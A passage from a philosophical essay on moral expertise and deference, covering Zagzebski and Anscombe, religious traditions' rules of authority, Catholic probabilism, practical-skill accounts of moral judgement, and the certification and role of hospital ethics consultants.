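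In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, Baril raised a different difficulty, that some people may live more harmoniously if they work out their moral and religious beliefs for themselves. Under Zagzebski's second test, these people should rely on themselves.

In *Communal and Institutional Trust*, the Australian philosopher Coady (2014), also a Catholic, argued that Zagzebski relied too heavily on trust. He pointed out that the people who run a religious institution are often not its wisest members. He argued that Church leaders who covered up the sexual abuse of children had failed as moral authorities, because the victims and other Catholics had trusted them to know what was right and to tell the truth. Coady also noted that many Catholics reject particular teachings without leaving the Church. He cited the campaigning group Catholics for Choice, according to which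 83 per cent of sexually active Catholic women who attend church at least weekly use a form of contraception that the Vatican forbids.

Zagzebski accepted much of this. A Catholic may conscientiously conclude that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular matter, but if she concludes this very often, she will have less reason to think the Church is generally more reliable than she is.

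### Anscombe on fallible teachers

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher and Catholic convert, had taken up the subject half a century earlier in a lecture at an abbey, "Authority in Morals" (1962). As *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* reconstructs it, the lecture began with a puzzle. Somebody has to teach children morals, and whoever does so needs some right to be believed. But parents and other teachers are sometimes wrong, and it seems that nobody can have a right to be believed when she says something false.

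Anscombe thought part of the trouble came from a view she attributed to Kant, that a person must work out his morality for himself. She compared conscience with memory. People have to rely on memory to judge what happened in the past, but she thought it foolish to treat one's own memory as final, and a sensible person checks the minutes of a meeting. Similarly, people have to rely on their own conscience to some extent, but it would be foolish never to let anyone else correct it. Taking advice does not remove a person's responsibility either. However obedient he is, Anscombe said, he "can hardly escape being [his] own pilot", because he still has to decide what the advice means for his situation.

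Anscombe solved the puzzle by weakening the teacher's right to be believed. A fallible teacher is entitled to have her pupils generally prepared to believe her, but she can't complain merely because they disbelieved her on one occasion. Anscombe also thought obedience mattered more than belief in moral education. Children learn mathematics by working out proofs rather than memorising true propositions, and they learn morals by practising what to do and what to avoid. This is persuasive about children, but it gives less reason to think that an adult should go on deferring once she has had the practice.

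Anscombe also denied that any moral truth could be known only through revelation. She thought a moral truth has to rest on facts, hopes or prospects from which a person could in principle have inferred it. God might reveal one of those facts. Fasting and other kinds of self-denial can look morbid, for example, but if we learn something about the soul or eternal life through revelation, we may be able to see for ourselves why moderate self-denial is good.

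If she is right, a believer who accepts this teaching about fasting defers impurely, in McGrath's sense, because the believer trusts her Church about the soul and draws the moral conclusion herself. That avoids the puzzle about pure moral deference, but her deference may still seem questionable. Hazlett, in *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, observes that believing in God on a friend's word seems as questionable as taking the friend's word on a moral issue. He also suspects that people's own opinions affect these reactions. Someone might take offence when a person condemns homosexuality because a preacher says so, but not object when a person condemns animal testing because a philosopher says so.

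### What four traditions ask of their followers

Religious traditions have argued for centuries about when people should defer, and few of them simply tell believers to obey.

In section 25 of *Lumen gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council distinguished levels of authority in Catholic teaching. The Church regards a teaching on faith or morals as infallible when the pope formally defines it, or when the bishops, in communion with him, agree that Catholics must hold it definitively. Most papal teaching isn't presented as infallible, but the council said Catholics still owe it "religious submission of mind and will". It said they should judge how firmly the pope intends a teaching from the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the teaching and how he words it.

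The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992) adds that a person must always obey the certain judgement of her own conscience. It also warns that her conscience may be mistaken, that she may be to blame if she made little effort to inform it, and that rejecting the Church's authority is one source of such mistakes. So a Catholic who remains certain that a teaching is wrong must act on her own judgement, but her Church will take the disagreement as a sign that she is mistaken.

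Islamic law expects people without legal training to follow a qualified jurist. These jurists rule on prayer, contracts and diet as well as on what philosophers would call morals. Sunni scholars have disagreed about whether a layperson must look for the best jurist or may ask any competent one. Al-Ghazali, writing in the early twelfth century, favoured looking for the best, and compared the layperson to the parent of a sick child in a town with two doctors. If the doctors disagree and the parent goes against the better one, he is negligent. He can tell which is better without knowing medicine, by reputation and by signs such as one doctor's deference to the other.

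Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest branch of Shia Islam, have formal rules for finding the best jurist. In his manual *Islamic Laws*, the Najaf jurist Ali al-Sistani says that people must reach their own conviction about the fundamentals of the faith. On practical questions, anyone who is not a qualified jurist must either follow one or act cautiously enough to comply with every jurist's opinion. When jurists disagree, laypeople must follow the most learned, the one best able to derive rulings from the sources. They can identify this person from their own knowledge, if they have enough, on the word of two upright experts whom two others don't contradict, or from other evidence that gives them confidence, such as the judgement of a group of scholars. These rules are sensible, but laypeople must still mostly rely on other experts to identify the most learned jurist, so the credentials problem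 remains.

The rabbis of the Talmud often settled disputes by majority vote. In a well-known story from the tractate Bava Metzia, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether a certain oven can become ritually impure. When his arguments fail to persuade them, he calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it uproots itself. A stream flows backwards, and then a voice from heaven declares that the law agrees with Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah, which tells judges to follow the majority.

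On this account even God's opinion doesn't decide what the law now requires, because God made the law but left its interpretation to human judges. That is a surprising answer to Socrates' question. The majority's vote makes a ruling binding, but it isn't evidence that the majority understands the law better than Eliezer, and the story implies that it doesn't. The Mishnah, an earlier collection of rabbinic law, also preserves minority opinions so that a later court can rely on them. According to its tractate Horayot, an ordinary person who sins by following a court's mistaken ruling is exempt from the usual offering, but a scholar who knew the court was wrong and followed it anyway must still bring one.

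Buddhists often cite the Kalama Sutta as a defense of free inquiry. The Kalamas, a people of northern India, tell the Buddha that teachers keep arriving in their town, each praising his own doctrine and disparaging the others', and that they can't tell who is right. The Buddha advises them not to rely on tradition, scripture or hearsay, and not to accept something because the speaker seems competent or is their teacher. He tells them to reject practices they know for themselves to be harmful and take up those that lead to welfare and happiness. He then gets them to agree that greed, hatred and delusion are harmful.

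This is the closest of the four to an independent check, since a person can try giving up anger and see what happens. But the Buddha also warns the Kalamas against relying on logic and on their own considered opinions, and tells them to take account of what the wise praise and blame. And while trying a practice can show that it makes people calmer or kinder, it can't show that calm and kindness are what matter, or settle a question such as abortion, on which people disagree about whose welfare counts.

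### Probabilism

Catholic theologians needed a rule for questions that the Church had not decided and that experts disagreed about. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican friar at Salamanca, proposed that if an opinion is probable, one may follow it even if the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" meant that an opinion had serious support from good arguments or from learned and respected theologians, not that it was more likely than not to be true. Francisco Suárez and others later supplied much of the reasoning behind the rule, which became known as probabilism.

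Suppose a merchant wants to invest in a partnership that guarantees him a five per cent return. Some theologians think this is usury, the sin of charging for a loan, and others think it is lawful.

1. The merchant must not sign while he thinks that signing may be a sin, because that would show he was willing to sin.
2. He therefore needs to be certain that he may sign, but he can be certain of this without settling what the theologians are arguing about.
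3. A law does not bind people if there is serious doubt about whether it exists.
4. If serious authorities or arguments support the view that the contract is lawful, there is serious doubt about whether any law forbids it.
5. So the merchant may sign with a clear conscience, even if the theologians who call it usury are more numerous or have better arguments.

Many theologians held that a priest hearing confession had to absolve someone who had followed a probable opinion, even if the priest disagreed with it. But the rule had exceptions. A hunter unsure whether the shape in the bushes was a deer or a man could not shoot merely because it was probably a deer, and a doctor had to choose the safer medicine.

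Zagzebski's test would have the merchant follow whoever is most likely to be right. Probabilism is almost the reverse, since Medina let him follow someone who is probably wrong. Medina's rule makes more sense as an account of when people deserve blame than as a way to find the truth. It seems unfair to condemn a merchant for doing what several respected theologians told him was permissible, particularly if he can't judge their arguments.

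Blaise Pascal thought the rule had corrupted the Church. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), written in defence of the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, a fictional Jesuit cheerfully explains to the narrator that a single serious theologian can make an opinion probable. A man who can't sleep without supper, for example, need not fast. The narrator protests that he wants what is certain, not what is merely probable. Pascal's complaint was that with enough theologians writing enough books, people could find an authority to permit almost anything they already wanted to do. The authority would then be following the customer. (Many Sunni jurists condemned a similar practice, in which people collect the most lenient ruling from each school of law.)

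Pascal chose his quotations to embarrass the Jesuits, and careful probabilists required the support of more than one lenient author. But probabilism could lead to laxity, and in the 1660s and 1670s popes condemned dozens of lax opinions, including the claim that even slight probability is enough to justify an action. They did not condemn probabilism itself. In 1690 Alexander VIII also rejected the opposite extreme, that a person may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions if a stricter one is safer. Alphonsus Liguori later allowed the more lenient opinion only where it had about as much support as the stricter one. His rule answers much of Pascal's complaint, but someone has to compare the support for the two opinions.

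### Rival traditions, reversals and outsiders

Cottingham (2014) observed in *Authority and Trust* that a devout Catholic from Dublin may reflect that if he had grown up in Baghdad, he might now defer to Islamic authorities just as sincerely. Students in both cities learn the same physics. The two religious traditions agree about a good deal, including murder, theft and care for the poor, but they disagree about divorce, alcohol and when war is justified, and people most want guidance on questions like these.

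As Cottingham reads her, Zagzebski thinks that people who face such a conflict have to ask which allegiance will better survive their own reflection, and that most will reasonably stay where they are. Cottingham finds this unsatisfying because the tradition has influenced that reflection. He suggests that people stop looking for a justification from outside the tradition and take part in its life, which may give them experiences that vindicate their trust. That is probably how most converts come to believe. But people in incompatible traditions report such experiences, so these experiences can't show which tradition is right. The general argument from disagreement also applies to philosophers.

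Some AI companies have tried to learn from many traditions without choosing between them. According to ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican that the moral questions about AI "are not questions a lab can answer", and that religious traditions had been considering them for millennia. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religions as sets of principles that a company can extract. He argues that followers of many religions don't see them mainly as systems of ethics, so this approach favours scriptural religions and distorts others.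 An average would also leave out the rules about who may decide. The rabbis, for example, counted only the votes of qualified judges.

Traditions have also contradicted their own earlier teaching. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to reduce Muslims and pagans to perpetual slavery, and as late as 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal authority, held that slavery was not in itself contrary to natural or divine law. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned slavery as an infamy. The Council of Vienne ruled in 1311–12 that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic, but the Church's 1917 code of law allowed lenders to charge legal interest.

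Defenders of the Church have a reasonable answer about usury. Medieval loans often went to people in distress, whereas a lender in a commercial economy gives up profits he could have made elsewhere, so the same principle may now permit moderate interest. A similar defense is hard to make for slavery, because its cruelty was as visible in 1452 as it is now. Some reply that popes never infallibly defined slavery as permissible. That protects the doctrine of infallibility, but it is little comfort to people who gave ordinary teaching the submission the Church asks for.

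Physicists have changed their minds too, but they can usually point to the observations that made them do so. Philosophers have also made moral errors, as Aristotle did in defending slavery. Religious people led much of the campaign against slavery, often by appealing to their own tradition. John Woolman, a tailor and travelling Quaker preacher, spent years persuading other Quakers to free their slaves, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers forbade their members to own any. His case supports trusting people who live by a religious discipline more than it supports trusting people who hold religious office.

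Religious authority may also seem to bind only believers. A council's instruction to Catholics to follow their bishops gives a Hindu no reason to accept a bishop's ruling on fertility treatment. But if Anscombe is right that no moral truth depends on revelation alone, the bishop may have reasons that the Hindu can assess, at least where they don't involve revealed facts. She would then be judging those reasons for herself rather than deferring to the bishop.

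Zagzebski would let outsiders go further. She thinks reflective people can recognise wisdom in figures as distant as Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha. An atheist who loses his temper every day might reasonably judge that a monk who has spent forty years learning to control his own temper knows better how to treat a difficult colleague. He might reasonably take the monk's advice on this without believing in rebirth, though he would have less reason to take the monk's word on euthanasia.

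## The case for people with practical experience, and for hospital ethicists

One view holds that moral expertise is a skill of judgement that people learn from cases. A monk who has learned to control his temper owes his authority more to forty years of practice than to Buddhist doctrine. Similarly, a hospice nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients may know what to say to a frightened family without having any theory or scripture to derive it from.

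Aristotle gave the classic account of practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act, in the sixth book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it requires knowledge of particular situations and they haven't yet met enough of them. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. He came close to recommending moral deference when he advised his audience to attend to the unproved opinions of older and experienced people as well as to proofs, because experience has given them an eye for what is right.

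### Learning to judge as doctors learn to read X-rays

Sliwa (2012) gives a modern version of the idea in *In defense of moral testimony*, as part of a wider argument that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice. She compares learning to apply a moral concept with learning to read X-rays. A trainee has to see many X-rays before she can tell harmless blotches from signs of disease, and she gets better at the tricky ones with practice. Learning to recognise unfair treatment may be similar.

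Sliwa also uses an example about manners. Anna knows what rudeness is and wants to avoid it, but she can't always tell whether an email she has written is rude. Her friend is just better at judging rudeness, and can tell which of two emails is ruder when they look the same to Anna. The friend is doing more than predicting whether the recipient will take offence, because people sometimes take offence unreasonably.

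If moral judgement works like this, differences in practice explain why some people are better than others on one kind of question but not on all of them. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may be more sensitive to fairness than an only child. But arguing over who gets the last slice of cake teaches a person little about when to break a confidence. This picture is more modest and easier to believe than Aristotle's, in which the wise person judges well about life as a whole.

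The comparison is weakest on feedback. A trainee often learns later, from a biopsy or an operation, whether the blotch was a tumour, but a mother who has settled a thousand quarrels may never learn which of her decisions were fair. Even when the shouting stops, she may only have appeased the louder child. She gets some feedback from the children's complaints and from imagining herself in their place, but all of it depends on somebody's moral judgement. Without an independent check like a biopsy, long practice might just make her more confident in a mistake.

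Sliwa's examples also involve applying a standard that the person already accepts. Anna doesn't need her friend to tell her that rudeness is bad. Sliwa doubts that learning to apply a standard is sharply distinct from coming to accept it. That doubt is plausible for a concept such as cruelty, which people extend as they notice new ways of hurting others, but less plausible for some of the questions people most want answered, such as whether it is wrong to eat pigs. Pig farmers and volunteers at animal sanctuaries both have years of experience with pigs, and they tend to disagree about this.

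### What Peter's housemates know

Karen Jones described a man named Peter in a 1999 article that Sliwa cites. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. The women he lives with can see it in behaviour that looks harmless to him, and Jones argues that he ought to take their word for it.

Peter seems much less foolish than the student who slept through Singer's lecture. He has good reason to think that he overlooks mistreatment that his housemates notice, because they have experienced it. They may know facts that he doesn't, for example that a visitor who talks over them never talks over Peter, in which case his deference would be impure in McGrath's sense. Or they may have seen exactly what he saw and recognised a pattern in it, as a radiologist would. His deference would then be pure, but it still seems sensible.

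Suffering a wrong can also teach people how bad it is. Someone who has heard the same joke every week for ten years knows how wearing it becomes, and a man hearing it for the first time is likely to underestimate this.

The housemates can still be wrong. Sliwa says that a person's background does not automatically give them good judgement, and that a woman may see sexism where there is none. People can also get used to a wrong and stop noticing it. In 1908 a group of British women founded a league to campaign against votes for women, so not all women who were denied the vote saw their exclusion the same way. Peter has better evidence if several housemates independently reach the same conclusion than if only one does.

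It is also unclear how far their authority extends. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguish an expert from someone who is merely well placed to answer a particular question. You have good reason to believe a stranger who checks a watch and tells you the time, but the stranger needn't be an expert on watches. Patients similarly know things about their own illness and values that their doctors don't. Peter's housemates seem to fall in between. They can judge new remarks, not just familiar ones, which takes more than reading a watch does, but this gives Peter no particular reason to take their word on euthanasia.

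### Experts who know and experts who act well

Some people with good moral judgement can't explain it. Bina and colleagues discuss the example of Julie, from a later paper by Sliwa. Julie is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing. When people ask her why, she shrugs and says it was just the right thing to do, or that it would have been unkind not to help.

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus proposed an explanation of how someone becomes like Julie. In their account, a child starts with a simple rule, such as never lying. She then learns exceptions, for instance when the truth would seriously hurt someone, and with enough practice she responds to familiar situations without thinking about rules. She returns to principles only when a situation is new to her.

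Bina and colleagues see two problems with treating Julie as the model of an expert. She can't justify herself to people who disagree with her, and her good reputation may only show that she fits the morality of her time. In 1750, a Virginia planter's neighbours might have thought he had excellent judgement, even though he owned slaves. People can easily recognise a skilled agent when they already agree about what good conduct is, but that is also when they least need an expert.

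Julia Annas and some other philosophers therefore require moral experts both to act well and to be able to explain their actions. Bina and colleagues think this would disqualify too many useful people. Their own pluralist view keeps both kinds of expert because, they argue, communities need several kinds of help. A family facing a decision about life support needs someone who can analyse a complicated problem. A teenager learning how to treat friends may get more from having someone like Julie to imitate. This is a sensible way to end a dispute about the word "expert", but it doesn't make either kind more trustworthy; the analyst, for example, may still argue brilliantly for the wrong conclusion.

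Priaulx and colleagues reach a similar view using a sociological theory from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who think expertise depends on tacit knowledge. People can't fully put this knowledge into words and have to learn it from those who already have it. Some tacit knowledge is specialist and some is nearly universal. Almost everyone who grows up in Britain becomes an expert speaker of English, for example. Collins spent three decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves. He can't do their physics, but he can discuss parts of it so fluently that nobody could tell him from a trained physicist.

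Priaulx and colleagues think this explains how moral expertise can be so widespread. People pick it up by growing up among other people, and members of ethics committees acquire a specialist form by working with experienced colleagues. In their view, a philosophy degree is neither necessary nor enough. Their account allows for experts in a subject that everybody knows something about, which Archard thought impossible.

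The analogy with language is awkward, because fluent speakers of English can't be mostly wrong about English when what they say largely determines what is correct. But the members of an ethics committee could become fluent in one another's way of thinking and still be wrong, and they have nothing like the detector that might show physicists they were all wrong about gravitational waves. Priaulx and colleagues say that others' agreement with people's decisions is largely irrelevant to whether those people are exercising moral skill. Their account therefore identifies people who are competent in a practice, which falls short of Goldman's requirement that an expert hold many true beliefs.

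### Whether a moral expert has to be good

Suppose an adviser tells her clients that it is wrong to buy clothes made by children, and explains the reasons well enough to convince them. But she buys such clothes herself, and when someone points this out, she isn't embarrassed or even interested.

Cholbi argued in 2007 that people would not trust an expert who seems unmoved by her own advice. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who contrasted practical wisdom with ordinary skills. Someone who deliberately misspells a word he knows how to spell is no worse at spelling, but someone who knowingly acts badly shows that he isn't practically wise.

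Bina and colleagues reply that judging an act to be wrong doesn't guarantee that someone will be motivated to avoid it. Julia Driver, whom Watson and Guidry-Grimes quote, suggested that Satan might know more about morality than anyone else. It would still be unwise to take his advice, because he is a liar.

This seems right about what knowledge requires, but people choosing an adviser still have good reason to care about character. When a doctor who smokes tells a patient to stop, the patient doesn't begin to doubt that smoking causes cancer, because the evidence doesn't depend on the doctor. The adviser's clients have much less independent evidence that her advice is right. If she ignores it herself, she may not believe it, or may not have grasped how bad child labour is. Her indifference is more worrying than weakness would be, because someone who buys the clothes and feels guilty at least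 seems to believe what she says.

For a skilled agent such as Julie the question hardly arises, since her expertise consists of behaving well.

### What a hospital ethicist does

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires each to have a way of dealing with ethical concerns. Many have a consultation service that staff can call about a particular patient, and a committee, a small team or a single consultant may respond. Watson and Guidry-Grimes think such a consultant needs a further kind of expertise, the ability to help other people make better moral decisions. A professor who knows every theory may lack it, and so may someone like Julie.

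In one of their examples, a 45-year-old man with a gangrenous leg has been refusing an amputation that would probably prolong his life. The infection is now about to kill him, and it is no longer clear whether he is capable of deciding. His wife says he isn't in his right mind and begs the surgeon to operate. His son says his father would rather die than be disabled. The nurses are increasingly uncomfortable about letting him die of something treatable. The surgeon, a trainee who can't reach the senior doctor, asks for an ethics consultation.

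The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main professional organisation for hospital ethics consultants in the United States, lists their tasks in its *HEC-C Program Application* (2021). They gather the medical, legal and personal facts, work out who should take part, and ask the people involved what they think is right. They consider how their own values might be influencing them. They then identify the ethically acceptable options, assess the arguments for each, and may recommend one. Afterwards they record the consultation and follow it up.

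In the case of the gangrenous leg, a consultant would probably first find out what the man said while he was clearly able to decide, and whether he understood that he would die. The answers might end the disagreement. If they didn't, someone would have to judge whether it is worse to let a man die when he would have changed his mind, or to cut off his leg when he meant what he said.

ASBH has become more willing to let consultants make such judgements. According to Watson and Guidry-Grimes, ASBH cautioned in its 1998 guidance against the idea that consultants have special standing in ethical decisions, because it feared they would displace patients and doctors. In the 2011 edition, it said that a consultant can sometimes be justified in calling a plan unethical, or in saying that only one option is acceptable. But in 2014 Edward Bergmann and Autumn Fiester denied that any ethicist is wise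 enough to rank conflicting values objectively. Watson and Guidry-Grimes don't answer them directly, but they suspect that Gesang was too cautious in holding that a philosopher can't flatly tell people their moral opinion is false. A consultant could surely tell a relative that it is false that amputation is always wrong, but a nurse could do the same, so questions this easy don't show that hospitals need a consultation service.

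### What the certificate certifies

In 2018 a commission supported by the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) began to certify healthcare ethics consultants. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and at least 400 hours of relevant experience in the previous four years, or ten weeks of full-time work. They also take a multiple-choice exam and promise to follow a code of ethics. The exam has 110 questions, according to Baylor College of Medicine. The college's blog called the requirements "fairly lenient" by medical standards.

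The certification exam for healthcare ethics consultants covers assessing a case, analysing it, running the consultation and evaluating the service. *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* (Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues, 2020), written by members of the commission, describes how they built the exam. Question writers had to justify each correct answer from a standard work in the field. The commission members chose multiple choice because examiners can mark it consistently and cheaply, but said they would welcome better ways to test reasoning and communication.

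An exam of this kind can show that someone knows what the profession accepts about topics such as confidentiality or informed consent, but not much about whether they have the practised eye that Aristotle and Sliwa describe. The commission's members acknowledged such limits, writing that certification "does not assure expertise for any professional". In *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, ASBH writes that the credential affirms "basic competence".

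The experience requirement comes closer to testing the skill. But Antommaria and colleagues also reported little evidence on whether consultants with more experience, or higher degrees, give better consultations. If people learn moral judgement from cases as they learn to read X-rays, the busiest consultants ought to be among the best. Many consultants, though, get little practice. In the commission's survey, 58 per cent handled ten or fewer formal consultations a year.

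Few consultants have the certificate. According to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*, 779 people had earned it by June 2023, out of more than 27,000 consultants in the United States. In *One Letter Apart*, the physician and ethics consultant Ellen Fox counted 1,010 people in the certificate's public directory on 2 August 2026, or about 4 per cent of consultants if the total has not changed. The rest can practise without it because no state board licenses ethics consultants as such. Fox also found that a private company offers a credential whose initials differ from ASBH's by one letter. Its only identifiable tests are open-book, and the company's directory listed one person.

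### Comparison with a cardiologist

The surgeon treating the man with gangrene might consult an ethicist, and might also ask a cardiologist whether the man's heart could withstand the operation. Both specialists study the case and give an opinion, but somebody else decides what to do. Nobody minds the surgeon consulting a cardiologist, but Watson and Guidry-Grimes, who use a kidney specialist in their comparison, say that many people find the idea of consulting a moral expert scandalous.

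Training explains some of the difference. An American cardiologist has usually spent about ten years in medical school and hospital training after college, and needs a licence. Many ethics consultants have long clinical training too, but the certificate doesn't require it. The cardiologist can also order an ultrasound scan that the surgeon may not be able to interpret, while much of what the ethicist knows about the case comes from the other people in the room.

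The most important difference is that cardiologists' decisions can be checked against what happens to their patients. If cardiologists keep approving patients who then die on the operating table, their colleagues will notice, and researchers can compare results across thousands of patients. ASBH also expects ethics consultants to evaluate their work, and suggests measuring things like satisfaction, the resolution of conflict and what people learned. These are worth having, but a family and a medical team could all be satisfied with a wrong decision.

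The contrast is less stark than it first appears, because both consultations involve facts and value judgments. A cardiologist can estimate that a patient has a one in ten chance of dying in surgery, but has no special knowledge of whether that risk is worth taking. And ethicists often supply facts. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a 60-year-old woman, possibly unable to make her own decisions, who asks to stop the dialysis that keeps her alive. Her doctor refuses because he regards this as a request for suicide, and he medicates her for agitation before the next session. An ethics consultant could tell him that American law distinguishes refusing treatment from suicide. If he believed the consultant, he would be trusting her knowledge of the law, which is as reasonable as trusting a cardiologist about the heart. The doctor and the consultant would still have to find out whether the woman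 could make the decision and, if she couldn't, judge what would be best for her.

### Authority to decide and authority from knowing better

The authority to decide is different from the authority that comes from knowing better, and people who object to moral experts often seem to have the first kind in mind. An institution can give someone the authority to decide even if that person knows very little. A driver has to stop when a police officer signals, even if the officer has misread the traffic. But nobody has to obey a geneticist. Watson and Guidry-Grimes point out that someone who rejects her claims about genes may be irrational, but hasn't violated her rights.

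A research ethics committee can stop a study even if its members have misjudged it, because the institution has given them that power, whereas a hospital ethicist usually can't stop an amputation, however good her judgement. Priaulx and colleagues think that many philosophers besides Archard reject the word "expert" because they confuse the power to decide with the authority that comes from expertise. Collins and Evans separate the two by giving experts authority over technical questions and leaving the final decision on policy to political institutions. Appointment to a committee may be some evidence of good judgement, but only if whoever made the appointment could recognise it.

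Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an adviser who has no power to decide. Zagzebski thinks people should replace their own reasons with the view of a genuine authority. Jennifer Lackey, as Watson and Guidry-Grimes report, objects that if a respected pastor declared women morally inferior to men, a listener who had set aside all her own reasons would have none left for rejecting the claim. Lackey thinks experts should be more like expert witnesses, whose testimony a jury weighs along with the other evidence, and she mentions hospital ethicists as an example.

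Zagzebski can still answer that people who weigh things up themselves will be right less often than those who simply follow the better judge. This held for the financial adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time. But nobody has such a figure for an ethics consultant, so Lackey's advice seems safer in a hospital.

Even if a consultant were always right, that would not give them the power to decide. If the man with gangrene had clearly been capable of making the decision, he could have refused the amputation even if his wife, the surgeon and the ethicist all correctly thought he was making a mistake. He would have had that right because it was his leg, even if he was not the best judge of what to do about it.

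## The view that nobody has special authority on morals

Some philosophers doubt that the ethicists who advise hospitals or the rabbis who rule on divorces know better than anyone else what is right. They may think that there is nothing to know about right and wrong, or that everybody already knows enough about it that nobody is in a position to instruct the rest.

### Knowledge that everyone shares

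In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), Protagoras, who charges for lessons in how to be good, tells Socrates a myth. Prometheus had given people fire and practical skills, but whenever they gathered in towns they wronged one another and scattered again, and wild beasts killed them. Zeus feared that humans would die out, so he sent Hermes to bring them justice and respect. Hermes asked whether to hand these out like medicine, where one doctor can treat many people, or to give everyone a share. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, because cities can't exist if only a few people have one.

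Protagoras uses the myth to explain why the Athenians listen only to specialists about a craft but let a smith or a cobbler advise them on public affairs. He adds that people laugh at a man who falsely claims to play the flute, and think he is sensible if he admits he can't play. But they think a man is mad if he publicly admits to being unjust.

There is a serious argument here even without Zeus. A town can manage with one doctor, but not with one honest person. This shows only that most people must be fairly good judges of right and wrong, however, not that they are equally good. Protagoras accepts as much. In a city where everyone had to play the flute, he says, everyone would play passably, but the talented would still play better. He then claims to be better than other people at helping them become good, which is why he charges. (A pupil who objects to the price can go to a temple, swear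 to what the lessons were worth, and pay that.)

The philosophers Thomas Reid and Immanuel Kant offered a better reason for thinking that moral knowledge is open to all. Reid wrote in 1788 that the path of duty must be plain because everybody is obliged to walk it. Kant had argued three years earlier that people need no science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good. He even thought an ordinary person might judge more surely than a philosopher, who is easily distracted by irrelevant considerations. An ordinary person can ask whether she could will that everyone act on the same principle as her. Pierson and Gibert give the example of someone who wants to break promises whenever it suits her. If everyone did that, promises would mean nothing and nobody could make them.

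The argument for this view is roughly that it is unfair to blame people for neglecting a duty they could not have known about. Any normal adult can deserve blame for acting wrongly, so any normal adult must be able to find out what is right. The argument does not apply to physics, because people don't need to understand relativity to be decent.

This argument is persuasive about basic duties, but people may need help to find out what their duties are. Everyone has to pay the right amount of tax, for example, and many people ask an accountant how much they owe. A Kantian may reply that people ought to see the reasons for their duties themselves. That would be an objection to deferring to others, but it wouldn't show that everyone sees the reasons equally well.

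Reid admitted that some moral questions are difficult, but he thought they seldom came up in practice. He also thought that learned people had no great advantage when they did, because someone who does his best to discover his duty is innocent even if he gets it wrong. That may be true, but a woman deciding whether to end her father's life support probably wants to make the right decision, even if she would be innocent of a wrong one.

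Kant's test can also be hard to apply. In 1797 he concluded that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most readers think Kant made a mistake somewhere. If they are right, Kant did not always apply his own test well, and some people apply it better than others, as McGrath suspected.

### Moral learning and bad judges

If everyone had equal access to moral truth, it would be hard to explain why anyone needs to learn it. Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, describes a four-year-old, Cynthia, who tries to steal her little sister's toy. Her father tells her that stealing is wrong and she believes him, which practically nobody finds odd.

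Defenders of equal access can reply that they meant only adults. Reid thought that conscience matures gradually and needs cultivation. Protagoras compared learning to be just with learning Greek, which children pick up from everybody around them, so that nobody seems to be the teacher. The comparison is a good one, since most children end up speaking their language about as well as their parents do. But moral learning doesn't seem to stop at eighteen. A woman of fifty may look back on how she treated her friends at twenty and conclude that she judged badly. If she is right, she was less well placed to judge then than she is now, and some of the older people around her were probably better placed than she was.

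Some adults are also plainly bad judges of right and wrong. Sliwa imagines Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake but can't decide whether a rescue would be worth ruining his expensive new suit, so he phones a friend to ask. She also imagines Ron, an extremist who is angry with a woman called Tamara and would like to kill her, but first asks his rabbi whether that would be permissible. Sliwa argues that both men look dreadful because they don't already know the answer, and that they should indeed ask someone. She compares them to people with severe colour-blindness, who can rely on almost anyone to tell them what colour something is.

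The cases of Sam and Ron show that adults are not all equally good moral judges. But the comparison with colour-blindness also helps Protagoras. Most people see colours about as well as anybody can, so the existence of a few colour-blind people doesn't show that there are colour experts. Moral judgement could be like that for questions as easy as Sam's, since any passer-by could tell him to save the child. It is much harder to believe that nearly everybody can judge as well as anyone whether it is wrong to eat meat, or when a war is justified.

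Equal access to moral knowledge is therefore most plausible where people least need advice. The view is close to Archard's claim that moral philosophers only build on common-sense morality. Both views are limited because people may share the same starting points but differ in how well they reason from them.

### Nothing to be expert about

If there are no moral facts, nobody can know more of them than anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes people who deny that moral properties exist from people who think the properties exist but depend on minds. Error theorists and emotivists such as Ayer belong to the first group, and subjectivists and constructivists belong to the second.

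In her conversation with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath compared the booing in Ayer's theory with cheering for the Yankees. It makes little sense to defer to anyone about which baseball team to cheer for, because there is no fact about which team deserves it. For an error theorist, moral experts would be rather like experts on who is a witch. No woman was ever a witch, so nobody can know which women were, though a historian can know what people believed about witches.

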